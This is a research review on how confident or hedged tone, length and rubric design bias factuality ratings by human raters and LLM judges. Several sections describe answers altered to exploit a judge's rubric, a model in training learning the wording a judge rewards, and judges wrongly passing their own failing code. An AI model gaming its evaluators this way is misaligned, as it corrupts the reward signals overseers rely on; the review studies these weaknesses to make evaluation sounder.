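The speaker scores best by stating 80%, the true rate. Hedging everything earns few points, and claiming near-certainty loses points overall. To apply the rule to ordinary prose, a developer would first have to convert words into probabilities. One approach is the decisiveness scoring used by Gani and colleagues, who gave their judge example phrases with values taken from studies of how people interpret those phrases. Any such conversion is approximate, and the developer would have to set it in the rubric in advance so that all raters treat "probably" alike.

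A simpler design keeps the yes/no format but has raters judge separately whether any claim is false, ignoring expressions of doubt, and whether the answer's confidence suits the evidence. A false claim fails both tests if it is stated confidently, but may pass the second if it is hedged. The developer can then decide how much weight to give each test.

Whichever rule the developer chooses, they have to specify in the factuality criterion how to read words like "may", whether a hedge reduces the penalty, and what to do about questions that experts haven't settled. They should also specify whether the rater counts errors per claim or only records whether the answer contains any, because cautious answers often make fewer claims.

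Ambiguity about hedges is unlikely to explain what Hosking and colleagues found. If the crowdworkers had been lenient toward hedged falsehoods, they would have reported fewer errors in cautious answers, but they reported more. The researchers might have been lenient themselves, which would make their error rate for cautious answers too low and overstate how well the crowdworkers found errors in them. But for the crowdworkers to have found no larger a share of the errors than at baseline, about 34% of the cautious answers would have needed to contain a factual error, nearly three times the 12.5% that the researchers recorded.

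## Whether tone alone changes the rating when the claims stay the same

Advocates and critics of splitting disagree about how much a confident tone changes a factuality rating when the claims stay the same. Hosking and colleagues' experiment can't settle this because its instructions changed the claims as well as the tone. A better test gives raters the same claims in different tones.

### Making pairs that differ only in tone

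The researcher starts with answers whose errors someone has already labelled, so that the new tone can't affect the labels. A person or a language model then writes each answer in several tones. For the false claim about hair, the versions might be:

- Hedged: "I'm not sure, but hair keeps growing after death."
- Plain: "Hair keeps growing after death."
- Assertive: "I'm certain that hair keeps growing after death."

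A researcher who compares only confident and hedged versions of an answer can't tell whether raters penalize hedges or reward confidence, so the comparison also needs a plain version. If the answer is long, the plain version should also go through the rewriting model, because rewriting alone can change a score. For *Style Over Substance?* (Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 5 rewrote research papers in confident and hesitant tones. One LLM judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash, gave the originals an average of 5.29 out of 10, the confident rewrites 4.74 and the hesitant ones 4.52. The rewriting model had also deleted references to appendices, which may partly explain the lower scores.

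It is hard to change the tone of an explanation without also changing its claims. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 explain in different tones why it had chosen option A in a physics question. One of the unsure explanations ended by saying that the correct answer was D. A reader who trusts that explanation less may be reacting to the contradiction rather than the tone.

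Researchers can check that the claims match by deleting the words that express confidence and comparing what remains. All three sentences about hair then become identical. For longer answers, someone who doesn't know the purpose of the experiment can list the claims in each version, and the researcher can drop any pair whose lists differ.

Software similarity scores can't replace this check. Macharla Vasu and colleagues report an average similarity of at least 0.997 out of 1 between original and rewritten passages, but changing one number in a long paper would hardly lower that score. They also used AlignScore, which estimates how well one text supports the claims in another. The confident rewrites scored 0.965 and the hesitant ones 0.895. Removing hedges and boosters (words such as "clearly" that strengthen a claim) raised the hesitant rewrites' score to 0.935, so hedging explained some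 of the apparent change in content but perhaps not all of it.

Each rater should see a given answer in only one tone, chosen at random. Someone who looked up a claim about hair growth while rating the hedged version would remember the result when rating the assertive one, which would make tone seem less important than it is. Each rater should also see a mix of tones across answers. Otherwise, if the stricter raters happened to get the hedged versions, their strictness would look like an effect of tone. An LLM judge has no access to earlier calls unless the prompt includes them, so the same judge can rate every version.

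Raters also shouldn't know which model wrote an answer. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) gave 162 people accurate, inflated or understated descriptions of the model they were about to use. Before using it, people who read an inflated description rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.79 for people who read an understated one. After three tasks the gap was smaller but still present, although the quality of the work depended only on the real model.

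### Calculating the effect and the number of ratings

Let $d_A$ be the share of assertive false answers in which raters report an error, and $d_H$ the same share for the hedged versions. Let $f_A$ and $f_H$ be the corresponding shares for error-free answers. The effects of tone are then

$\text{effect on detection} = d_A - d_H$

$\text{effect on false alarms} = f_A - f_H$

If raters mark fewer false claims as wrong when the tone is assertive, and the share of true claims they mark as wrong falls by a similar amount, the tone has made them more lenient towards all claims. If the share falls only for false claims, the tone has made errors harder for them to spot.

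Suppose raters report errors in 30% of the hedged false answers, and the researcher wants to be able to detect a fall of five percentage points, to 25%, in the assertive versions. For the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of that size, the number of ratings needed for each tone is about

$n = \dfrac{7.85\,[\,d_H(1-d_H) + d_A(1-d_A)\,]}{(d_H - d_A)^2} = \dfrac{7.85 \times (0.21 + 0.1875)}{0.05^2} \approx 1{,}250$

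The constant 7.85 comes from the significance level and the 80% chance of detecting a real drop. With 1,250 ratings per tone, an observed drop of five points would have a 95% interval of about 1.5 to 8.5 points. Detecting a ten-point drop would take 290 ratings per tone, and detecting a 2.5-point drop about 5,100.

If each person rates 20 answers, 2,500 ratings take 125 people. This assumes that everyone sees both tones, so that each rater's strictness affects both and largely cancels out. With a separate group for each tone, the researcher would have to allow for the similarity between one person's ratings. A correlation of 0.05 between them would multiply the number of ratings needed by $1 + 19 \times 0.05 = 1.95$, and the experiment would need about 244 people.

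Error-free answers also need ratings, but fewer if raters rarely flag errors in them. About 430 ratings per tone would be enough to detect a fall in the rate of these false alarms from 10% to 5%. At the rate Hosking and colleagues paid, the 2,500 ratings of false answers would cost only £750.

### How people respond

Steyvers and colleagues found that people trust an answer more when its explanation sounds surer. In their main test, 179 people each saw 40 answers to exam or trivia questions, from one of three models, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. Each explanation expressed one of three levels of certainty ("not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure") and was long, short or without reasons. Each step up in certainty raised people's confidence, whichever model had written the explanations. The Bayes factor for each step was above 100, meaning the data were over 100 times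 as likely if the tones differed in their effect as if they didn't.

Longer explanations also raised confidence without helping people tell right answers from wrong ones. When participants saw one right and one wrong answer with long explanations, they gave the right one the higher probability 54% of the time on average, compared with 57% when the answers came without reasons. Guessing would give 50%. A fair test of tone therefore has to compare answers of similar length.

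The models wrote a new explanation for each tone, so some of the reasons changed too, as in the physics example. The versions without reasons don't have this problem, because "I am sure that the answer is [A]" and "I am not sure that the answer is [A]" differ only in the confidence they express. In a further experiment with 81 people, the model rewrote its original explanation to sound more or less sure, which kept the content of full explanations more consistent. In the published example, the physics reasoning stayed almost word for word the same.

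Steyvers and colleagues report how well participants judged these rewrites, but not participants' average confidence for each tone. Their results still give indirect evidence that tone mattered. When the researchers kept only the ratings where the tone matched the model's internal confidence, participants ranked a right answer above a wrong one 68 to 69% of the time, compared with 59 to 60% for the original explanations. This improvement would be very unlikely if participants had ignored the tone. Its size is less certain, because the researchers chose the cut-offs between low, medium and high confidence that gave the best results.

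Participants rated correctness, so tone affected their judgment of whether the answers were true, not just their overall impression. But they had little other evidence to use. The people who rated trivia answers were told not to look them up, and when people in the exam experiments replaced the model's choice with their own, they were right only 33% of the time. For someone who can't check an answer, "I am not sure" is a sensible reason to doubt it. The experiment doesn't show whether a confident tone would also make raters miss an error that they had the time and means to find.

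*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) includes a small test with human judges. The researchers used GPT-4o to add hedging or assertive wording to short answers from two chatbots. Nine people each judged 100 answers against the accepted answers, with three people assigned to each tone. They judged 87.3% correctly in both the plain and the assertive versions and 87.0% in the hedged versions, a difference of one judgment out of 300.

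So hedges seem to matter little when a rater only has to compare an answer with a key, but the test couldn't rule out a moderate effect. Even if all 300 judgments were independent, a test of this size would usually miss a difference smaller than about eight points. A rater could also become stricter without any change in accuracy, because rejecting one more right answer and one more wrong answer leaves the number of correct judgments the same.

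Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) mainly study LLM judges in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, but they also had people evaluate two kinds of rewritten prose, one with extra explanatory phrases and the other with its tone altered, for example by adding scholarly terms. They conclude that the rewriting preserved the quality of the answers as people rated it. This gives some reassurance about the rewrites, but it is little evidence of whether people resist a confident tone, because a scholarly term doesn't express certainty and people can rate two answers as equally good without checking either for factual errors.

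Human ratings also can't confirm both that the content stayed the same and that tone has no effect. If confident wording hides errors, raters might give equal scores to an original and a confident rewrite that introduced a mistake. Equal ratings are good evidence that tone doesn't matter only if someone has checked in another way that the claims match.

### LLM judges penalize hedges more than they reward confidence

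*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* gives much more data on LLM judges. Each judge saw a question, the accepted answers and a chatbot's answer, and replied yes or no to whether the chatbot's answer was correct. The table shows how often five judges rejected GPT-4's answers to 1,000 questions, of which 844 were right and 156 wrong.

| Judge | Right answers rejected: plain | Assertive | Hedged | Wrong answers rejected: plain | Assertive | Hedged |
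| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 17.4% | 22.1% | 22.6% | 85.3% | 91.1% | 89.8% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 13.5% | 13.5% | 11.5% | 91.7% | 91.4% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 7.3% | 8.8% | 26.3% | 82.1% | 83.3% | 88.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.0% | 9.9% | 52.2% | 46.8% | 61.6% | 87.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 5.2% | 5.6% | 8.2% | 67.9% | 73.7% | 76.2% |

Four of the five judges rejected more answers, both right and wrong, when the answers were hedged. Hedging did little to help GPT-4o find errors. It raised the share of wrong answers that GPT-4o rejected by 6.5 percentage points, but raised the share of right answers it rejected by 19. GPT-4o marked 19% of plain answers and 36% of hedged answers as wrong, when the true error rate was 15.6% for both.

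The same four judges rejected more of both kinds of answers when the wording included a booster than when it was plain. Nearly all of the difference between GPT-4o's ratings of hedged and assertive answers comes from how it treats hedges, so a developer who compared only those two styles could wrongly conclude that it rewards confidence.

Some of the extra rejections may have been reasonable. The researchers drew their hedges from phrases that language models often use, including "seems unlikely", "it is possible", "it could be" and "I don't know". Adding "seems unlikely" to a true claim can make it false, and "I don't know" can read as a refusal to answer. More than a quarter of the hedges could alter or withdraw the claim in these ways. So not every pair meets the standard for a content-preserving rewrite, and the figures probably overstate style contamination.

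In one of the tests that compared two answers, the judge had to pick the one that correctly followed an instruction. GPT-4o did so in 93.3% of cases when both answers were plain, and in 88.3% when only the correct one was hedged. Warning judges that such wording could be deceptive, or having them reason before answering, reduced the effect of tone but didn't remove it.

Hedging had a much larger effect when the judge chose between two models' answers. Both answers, one or neither might be correct, so the choice was closer to an overall preference. Llama 3 70B preferred the stronger model's answers 58.6% of the time when neither model's answers contained hedges, but only 22.8% of the time after the researchers added hedges to the stronger model's answers. Its correctness verdicts on GPT-4's answers had changed by only 3 to 8 points. This is consistent with tone having less influence when the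 question is factual and has a known answer. But the tasks also differed, and the judge had no accepted answers to consult when choosing between the two models, so the comparison doesn't show how much the narrower question itself helped.

All five judges are old, and a confident tone rarely misled the newer ones that Yin and colleagues tested.

Xu and colleagues measured only the overall scores, from 1 to 10, that seven LLM judges gave to answers to 4,500 questions. Adding scholarly terms raised the average score from Llama 3.1 8B by about 0.17 points. The effect ranged from 0.02 on school mathematics to 0.34 on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

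Statements about the answer affected its score more than its tone did. A note that the response "has been carefully revised and professionally refined" raised the same judge's score by about 0.78 points, and a note that most reviewers had found it unhelpful lowered the score by 1.56. Neither note changed the answer or its claims. Xu and colleagues also reproduced the lower scores without editing the text, by shifting the judge's internal activations in a particular direction, and largely restored the scores by shifting the activations back.

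### When hesitant wording makes research look less sound

The rewriting experiment by Macharla Vasu and colleagues is more informative because the judges gave scores for several qualities as well as an overall rating. The experiment used 504 papers submitted to the 2026 ICLR conference, half accepted and half rejected. Six LLM judges reviewed the confident and hesitant versions separately and rated each from 1 to 10. The researchers counted a rating above 4.5 as acceptance.

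| Judge | Confident version scored higher | Hesitant version scored higher | Accepted only when confident | Accepted only when hesitant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 8% | 5.6% | 1.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 6% | 21.0% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% | 27% | 15.1% | 10.1% |
| Gemma 3 | 52% | 9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3 VL | 36% | 10% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| GLM 4.7 | 55% | 19% | 19.6% | 7.9% |

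All six judges favored the confident version. Some decisions change by chance, so the two acceptance columns have to be read together. Gemini's scores varied a lot when it reviewed the same paper repeatedly, and its decisions often changed in both directions. The net gain from a confident tone was 5 percentage points for Gemini and about 18 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Gemma and Qwen accepted nearly everything, so tone could hardly change their decisions.

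Claude's decisions depended more on tone than any other judge's did, even though its scores for the original papers were closer to the average human score than a typical human reviewer's were. Macharla Vasu and colleagues didn't have people review the rewrites, so we don't know whether human reviewers would have responded the same way.

Here too, hedges seem to account for most of the drop in scores. The hesitant versions scored below the originals with all six judges, but the confident versions scored above them with only two, GPT-5.5 and Gemma 3. That comparison is uneven, because the hesitant versions had about nine times as many hedges as the originals, while the confident ones had fewer than twice as many boosters. A more direct test with three of the judges avoids this problem. Adding hedges to the confident versions lowered scores from all three, while removing boosters lowered them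 only for Claude. Adding boosters to the hesitant versions lowered their scores.

Only two of these four rewrite studies had raters judge directly whether an answer was correct. Steyvers and colleagues asked people for the probability that it was, and *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* collected yes/no verdicts from people and LLM judges who could see the accepted answers. Hosking and colleagues had crowdworkers search a long answer for errors, which neither of these two studies did. Xu and colleagues have only overall scores from their LLM judges. In the reviews of research papers, two criteria come close to a factuality rating, each scored from 1 to 4. Soundness covers whether the method is valid and consistent, and evidence covers whether the experiments support the claims.

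All six judges tended to give the confident version higher scores for soundness, evidence and the significance of the work, but only three gave it significantly higher scores for clarity. Confident wording therefore had its most consistent effects on the criteria that concern the research itself. If the judges had only formed a better general impression of confident papers, clarity scores should have risen as well.

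The researchers also made versions with a wider or narrower range of academic words and sentence structures, to imitate native and non-native writers. Four judges found the versions with the wider range clearer, but none gave them a significantly different overall rating, and the scores for soundness and evidence hardly changed.

The lower evidence scores for hesitant papers are hard to justify by the size of their claims, because weaker claims need less evidence. But some rewrites changed more than the tone. Macharla Vasu and colleagues illustrate their method with a passage from their own paper, which states that a rewrite "should preserve" the scientific content of the original. The confident version says the rewrite "preserves" it, which turns a requirement into a claim that the method works. A judge could reasonably consider that version sounder. The higher soundness scores are still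 good evidence that style affects separate criteria in LLM judges, but part of the difference may reflect real changes in what the papers claimed.

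## Whether separate questions shrink the effect of style

Even if tone affects factuality ratings, asking about factuality separately may still be worthwhile, because tone may affect overall scores more. A direct test would take answers that differ only in style and have the same raters grade each one both with an overall score and with separate questions. Five studies each cover part of this test.

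*Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji, 2023) varied the length of answers and the mistakes in them. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) made summaries more assertive. Pombal and colleagues tested whether judges favor their own answers, and Li and colleagues tested whether rubrics help judges evaluate answers altered to mislead them. Rao and Callison-Burch did not change the answers, but compared judges that saw one criterion at a time with judges that saw the whole rubric.

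| Study | Raters | What varied | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wu and Aji | GPT-4, crowdworkers, experts | Length, language mistakes, factual errors | Length had much less effect on GPT-4's accuracy ratings than on its overall preferences, but crowdworkers changed little |
| Tapwal and colleagues | Five small LLM judges | Assertiveness, padding | Naming criteria went with larger shifts, and quoting evidence before scoring with almost none |
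| Pombal and colleagues | Nine LLM judges | Whether the judge wrote the answer | Rubrics had less favoritism than comparing two answers, and about as much as direct scoring |
| Li and colleagues | Six LLM judges | Alterations that exploit the rubric | Rubrics helped slightly on ordinary answers and hurt slightly on altered ones |
| Rao and Callison-Burch | Three LLM judges | One criterion at a time or all together | Agreement with human labels was mostly similar |

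### Long answers and language mistakes

Wu and Aji had GPT-4 answer 40 questions whose answers most people could judge without expertise. For each question, it wrote a correct answer and separate versions with one minor factual error, about three minor errors, about three major errors, spelling mistakes, or serious grammar mistakes. The minor errors were mostly invented names and wrong numbers. The major ones included bad advice, such as drinking ten cups of coffee a day to relieve stress. GPT-4 wrote each version at two lengths, about 100 words and about 50 words, and the researchers edited answers that didn't follow the instructions.

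Raters compared the answers two at a time, and Wu and Aji converted their choices into Elo ratings. This system comes from chess, and the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other:

$\text{expected share of wins for A} = \dfrac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$

Here the players are the 12 kinds of answer, $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the ratings of two of them, and every kind starts at 1000. A 100-point lead predicts a win in 64% of comparisons, and a 400-point lead in 91%.

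When GPT-4 judged which answer was better overall, it ranked long answers with about three minor errors (1206) above short correct ones (1096). When it judged only accuracy, it ranked the short answers (1158) above the long ones (993). Some of the original preference arose because GPT-4 gave too little weight to errors it had noticed. Its written justifications sometimes identified factual errors in a long answer that it still preferred to a short correct one.

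The table shows how many points a correct 100-word answer lost after each change when GPT-4 was the judge. In the last column, GPT-4 judged accuracy, helpfulness and language in a single request.

| Change to the answer | Overall | Accuracy, asked alone | Accuracy, asked with the others |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Half the length | 386 | 42 | 138 |
| Spelling mistakes | 269 | 61 | 106 |
| Serious grammar mistakes | 711 | 182 | 373 |
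| About three minor factual errors | 276 | 207 | 230 |
| About three major factual errors | 621 | 406 | 479 |

Halving the length of a correct answer lowered its overall rating more than adding three minor errors did. On accuracy alone, halving the length lowered the rating only a fifth as much as the errors did. The long version's predicted win rate against the short one was 90% overall but only 56% on accuracy. For this judge, asking about accuracy separately removed most of the effect of length from the accuracy rating.

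The fall from 386 points to 42 overstates how much bias the separate question removed. The overall prompt told GPT-4 to consider the level of detail, which gave it a reason to prefer long answers, so part of that preference came from following instructions.

Language mistakes affected the accuracy rating more than length did. A true answer with serious grammar mistakes lost 182 points on accuracy, nearly as many as a well-written answer with three minor factual errors. Some of that drop may have occurred because the mistakes made claims hard to understand. The rest is style contamination, like the effect of misspellings that Hu and colleagues found.

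### What happens when the ratings are recombined

Wu and Aji recommend reading the three ratings separately, but a developer who wants a training reward needs a single number. A simple average of GPT-4's separate ratings is 1147 for long answers with about three minor errors and 1122 for short correct ones. The short answers ranked higher on accuracy, but averaging puts the long ones ahead again because they did much better on helpfulness (1248 against 1009).

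The developer can reverse the ranking again by giving accuracy more weight. If helpfulness and language split the rest equally, short correct answers come out ahead once accuracy has more than about 42% of the weight. This threshold is only a rough guide, because averaging Elo ratings from separate contests is crude. Still, the result supports the advocates' view that the choice of weights matters, and it shows that equal weights can leave the original problem in place.

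By the same rough calculation, the remaining influence of length on correct answers is 55% with equal weights and 44% when accuracy has half the weight. Some of this influence is desirable, since a longer answer may be more helpful because it contains more information, whereas a more confident tone adds no information about the subject.

### Why the crowdworkers didn't improve

The crowdworkers' preference for long answers changed little when they rated accuracy separately. They rated long answers with about three minor errors above short correct ones both overall (1032 against 970) and on accuracy (1036 against 963). Halving the length of a correct answer lowered its overall score by 121 points and its accuracy score by 93, about three quarters as much.

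The workers' accuracy ratings for short correct answers (963) and short answers with several major errors (955) were almost equal. With an eight-point gap, the correct answer would be expected to win only 51% of comparisons. The workers mostly missed the errors, so reweighting couldn't help.

The crowdworkers may have done too little checking for the new question to help. The interface made them wait 20 seconds before submitting a comparison but did not require them to look up the claims. They also answered all three questions on one screen, while GPT-4 received each question in a separate request. When GPT-4 answered all three together instead, its accuracy ratings depended more on length and grammar, so the crowdworkers might have done somewhat better if asked only about accuracy.

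Wu and Aji also recruited 20 experts, whom they defined as people with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country. In the experts' ratings, halving a correct answer's length lowered its score by 133 points overall and 140 on accuracy. But they judged only 200 pairs, and some kinds of answer appeared in as few as 28 of them, so the difference could easily be chance. The experts were better than the crowdworkers at recognizing factual errors.

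The human ratings are probably a better guide to current practice than GPT-4's, because newer models have long surpassed this version of GPT-4, while crowdworkers still need time to check facts. Length also differs from tone, because a rater can see that a short answer contains no errors but may need outside information to tell that a confident claim is false.

### Assertive summaries and named criteria

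The study by Tapwal and colleagues bears more directly on tone. They had five small open models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters each, compare two summaries of the same document. In most of their experiments, one language model had written both summaries as paraphrases with the same content, so a tie was usually the right verdict. When two people checked 100 pairs, one chose a tie for 94 and the other for 92.

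The researchers then rewrote one summary in each pair to sound more assertive while keeping its factual content, although they don't describe a check that the claims stayed the same. The judges used three procedures:

- **Direct verdict:** The judge chooses the better summary or a tie, and briefly explains the choice.
- **Named criteria:** The judge does the same, but with an instruction to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency.
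- **Evidence first:** The judge writes notes on each criterion and quotes passages to support them. It can't change the notes afterwards. It then scores each criterion from 0 to 5 using only those notes, and adds up the scores to reach a verdict.

Tapwal and colleagues measured the effect of tone in two ways. The absolute shift is the rise in the share of verdicts that favor the rewritten summary, compared with verdicts on the original pair. The directional measure is

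$\text{directional measure} = \dfrac{a}{a + b + t}$

where $a$, $b$ and $t$ are the rises in the shares of verdicts for the assertive summary, for the other summary and for a tie. A fall counts as zero. The measure is close to 1 when nearly all the movement is toward the assertive summary, even if few verdicts moved.

The table shows the range across the five judges. The last column gives the share of explanations whose language matched the assertive cue, as measured by an automatic text comparison.

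| Procedure | Directional measure | Absolute shift (percentage points) | Explanations matching the cue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct verdict | 0.35 to 0.65 | 4 to 11 | 48% to 67% |
| Named criteria | 0.90 to 0.96 | 8 to 14 | 50% to 70% |
| Evidence first | 0.00 to 0.15 | 0 to 2 | 18% to 26% |

Padding a summary with redundant text instead gave almost the same pattern, with directional measures of 0.35 to 0.70, 0.90 to 0.97 and 0.00 to 0.18. If these results are right, telling a judge to consider accuracy and three other qualities can make it more sensitive to an assertive tone. Tapwal and colleagues suggest that assertive wording gets too much credit on criteria such as fluency.

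The direct and named-criteria procedures differ much less in their absolute shifts than on the directional measure. The absolute shifts are also hard to compare because the two procedures had different baselines. Before the rewriting, the judges that gave direct verdicts never chose a tie and picked each summary about half the time, so only about half of their verdicts could move toward the assertive summary. The judges with named criteria chose a tie in 71 to 84% of pairs, so most of their verdicts could move. As a share of the verdicts that could have moved, the shifts were similar, at roughly 8 to 22% for direct verdicts and 9 to 18% for named criteria.

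A labelling experiment in the same paper shows how this can mislead. The researchers labelled one summary as the work of a language model and the other as the work of an older summarizing program. When asked to choose directly, Gemma, one of the judges, picked the first summary in 54% of pairs without labels and in all of them with labels. When given named criteria, it picked that summary in 10% of pairs without labels and 68% with labels. The labels raised the share by more with criteria (58 points) than without (46 points), but Gemma still picked the summary labelled as a language model's less often when it used criteria.

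The reported values of the directional measure may also not match its published formula. If a judge never chooses a tie, every verdict that one summary gains must come from the other, so the measure can only be 0 or 1. The direct verdicts included no ties before the rewriting, but the measure ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 for them. Either these judges began choosing ties when one summary became more assertive, or the researchers calculated some figures differently from the formula.

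It is also unclear whether the named-criteria procedure splits the rating into separate questions. In the paper's description, the judge scores each criterion and combines the scores with weights, but under the printed prompt, the judge gives only an overall verdict and a short explanation. If the judges received that prompt, they gave holistic ratings with a list of qualities in mind. The result would then be evidence against merely naming criteria as a way to shrink the effect of style, but it wouldn't show what happens when a developer collects separate ratings.

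In the printed prompts, only the evidence-first procedure asks for separate scores, and tone affected it least. But it also requires quoted evidence and a fixed way of adding up the scores, so the experiment can't show which of the three changes mattered. Quoting might help because it makes the judge look at the content before settling on a preference. A fairer comparison would add a procedure with separate scores but no quotations.

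The evidence-first judges also called a tie in 82 to 94% of the original pairs. Ties are appropriate for near-identical summaries, but a judge that always called a tie would also appear resistant to tone. Tapwal and colleagues compared summaries of unequal quality, but they don't report those results separately for each judging procedure. A test of separate questions would also need pairs in which the assertive summary contains an error, to see whether the judge reports it.

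The judges were small models, and the paper gives no confidence intervals or measure of how much the results vary between runs. The judges decided only which summary was better overall, so we don't know how tone affected accuracy scores in particular. The large advantage of the evidence-first procedure is promising, but the smaller difference between direct verdicts and named criteria is weak evidence that splitting the question makes things worse.

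### Judges that favor their own answers

Research on whether judges favor their own answers offers an analogy. An answer's author, like its tone, should not affect whether the answer satisfies a criterion. Pombal and colleagues tested for this favoritism with instructions that a computer program can check, such as using no commas. They divided how often a judge gave too much credit to its own answers by how often it did so for answers from unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no favoritism.

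Nine open models judged the answers in four ways, with the same criteria each time. They compared two answers, gave one answer a single score for the fraction of criteria it satisfied, gave yes/no verdicts on all criteria at once, or gave each verdict in a separate request. Favoritism was much stronger when judges compared two answers than in the other formats. Separate verdicts did about as well as the single score.

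The improvement therefore seems to come from judging one answer at a time, whether or not the judge gives separate verdicts. A developer who replaced pairwise comparisons with a rubric would see less favoritism and might wrongly credit the separate questions. However, the single score in this experiment already used explicit criteria, so the result doesn't show how a rubric compares with a score based on a general impression.

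A model can still strongly favor its own output when the criterion is objective. In an experiment on computer code, each criterion was whether the code passed a particular automatic test. When code failed the test, GPT-5 wrongly marked it as passing 38% of the time if the code was its own, compared with 1.9% for code from unrelated models. GPT-5 writes better code than most of those models, so its mistakes may be harder to spot. But on tests that both GPT-5 and another strong model had failed, GPT-5 was still 5 to 12 times as likely to wrongly pass its own code as the other model's, depending on the model.

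The wording of the criterion may also matter. On the medical test HealthBench, some criteria describe a fault, such as failing to give accurate information, and an answer loses points if the judge says yes. The question "Does this answer contain a factual error?" has the same form. Judges favored their own answers slightly more on HealthBench's fault criteria, where grading their own answer raised their odds of being too generous by about 8% more than on positive criteria.

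Pombal and colleagues didn't isolate the effect of style. A judge might favor its own answers because it recognizes the phrasing, or because it repeats a mistake it made when writing them. On the code test, the nine open judges overrated their own answers when they recognized them (a ratio of 1.88) but not when they didn't (0.72). This suggests that recognition contributes to the overrating, but it doesn't show that judges also overrate assertive answers from other models.

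### Rubrics and answers altered to exploit them

Li and colleagues tested what happens when answers are tailored to a rubric. They started with 1,056 pairs of answers in which the better answer was known, and a language model wrote a rubric for each pair. Another model then altered the worse answer to exploit the rubric, with limits meant to preserve the answer's meaning. Six LLM judges scored the answers with and without the rubric. The table gives the average share of pairs in which the judges ranked the better answer higher.

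| Pairs | Without rubric | With rubric |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 69.7% | 70.8% |
| Altered | 67.9% | 66.9% |

Rubrics raised the accuracy of five of the six judges on ordinary pairs, by up to 3.3 percentage points, and slightly lowered the accuracy of the other. On altered pairs, they lowered the accuracy of all six, by 0.1 to 2.2 points. The alterations reduced accuracy by an average of just under two points without rubrics and just under four with them. The differences are small, and some of the individual changes could be due to chance.

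The alterations were specific to the rubric, so it isn't surprising that they worked better on judges that used it. They also changed more than tone. The experiment is most relevant to a developer who uses the same rubric repeatedly, because a model in training could learn which wording the judge rewards. It is weaker evidence about whether a rubric protects a judge from an ordinary answer that sounds confident.

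### One question at a time or the whole list

Splitting the questions can mean asking for several ratings in one request or making a separate request for each. In Wu and Aji's experiment, halving the length of a correct answer lowered GPT-4's accuracy rating by more than three times as many points when it rated accuracy, helpfulness and language together as when it rated accuracy alone. Serious grammar mistakes lowered the accuracy rating about twice as much when the three were rated together. The penalties for three minor or major factual errors rose by less than a fifth, so a wider spread of ratings doesn't fully explain the larger effects of length and grammar.

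Separate requests also changed which answers scored higher. In the combined request, GPT-4 rated long answers with one minor factual error as more accurate than short correct ones (1221 against 1146). In separate requests, it rated the correct answers higher (1158 against 1120). Wu and Aji had told GPT-4 to judge each quality independently, but they suspect that the ratings influenced one another anyway. Sunkavalli's essay scores also showed less halo with separate requests.

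Pombal and colleagues, however, found that judges favored their own answers slightly more when they saw one criterion at a time than when they saw all of them. They suggest that a narrow question may make it easier for a judge to excuse a failure in its own answer. If this also happens with tone, a judge that sees only one criterion might more readily accept a confident but false statement, but none of these studies tested this.

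Asking about each kind of problem separately can raise both the detection rate and the number of false alarms. Li and colleagues had a judge look for problems in dialogues where an AI model played a character. When the judge looked for many kinds at once, it reported no more than about 15 problems, even if a dialogue contained 20. When it checked one kind at a time, this limit disappeared, but it reported one or two problems in dialogues that had none.

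The same researchers altered some answers to exploit judges' tendency to give similar scores on every criterion. In creative writing, scores rose noticeably for an average of 11% of answers without the alteration and 28% with it. In role-play, where judges assessed each dimension independently, the shares were 12% and 18%. Li and colleagues attribute the smaller increase in role-play partly to the independent assessment. The tasks and scoring scales also differed, so this comparison can't show how much independent assessment helped.

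Rao and Callison-Burch provide the largest recent comparison of the two formats. Three inexpensive LLM judges from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek applied rubrics to nine sets of human-labeled texts, first one criterion at a time and then with the whole rubric at once. This gave 27 comparisons of how often a judge agreed with the labels. The two formats were equivalent to within five percentage points in 16 of them. Seven were inconclusive, and four showed a clear difference, two in favor of each format.

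After the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons, only the two results that favored the whole rubric remained significant. Both came from essays by English learners, where using the whole rubric raised agreement by 5.9 points for OpenAI's judge and 6.1 points for Google's. With the essays excluded, neither format was clearly better on average for any judge.

The OpenAI and DeepSeek judges gave different verdicts on 24% and 23% of criteria when each criterion was sent in a separate request instead of the whole rubric at once, and Google's judge did so on 12%. Some of these changes are random, because repeating an identical whole-rubric request on a sample of the texts changed 14%, 12% and 7% of verdicts, respectively. Separate requests also cost about 1.8 times as much for the OpenAI and Google judges. The extra cost may be justified if separate requests reduce the effect of style,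 but they do little to improve agreement with human labels.

The human labels may themselves reflect style. One of the nine sets contained explanatory answers by ChatGPT and by Reddit users. A rule based only on whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user wrote an answer matched 68.1% of the human labels. The three judges, assessing the answers one criterion at a time, matched between 65.0% and 71.6%.

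## Whether checking against evidence removes the effect

On the verification view, splitting a rating into separate questions helps so little because it doesn't add to what the rater knows. A rater who can't or doesn't check a claim has to judge it partly by how it sounds, however many questions the rating includes. A rater who has looked the claim up no longer needs the tone as a clue, even when giving a single overall score.

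### Having the evidence and using it

Several earlier results fit this view. In the experiments by Sah, Moore and MacCoun, confidence stopped helping an inaccurate adviser once people learned the true weights. People who compared short answers with a list of accepted ones did about equally well whatever the tone. Wu, Hu and colleagues gave crowdworkers Wikipedia passages, and the crowdworkers usually agreed on whether a sentence contained an error.

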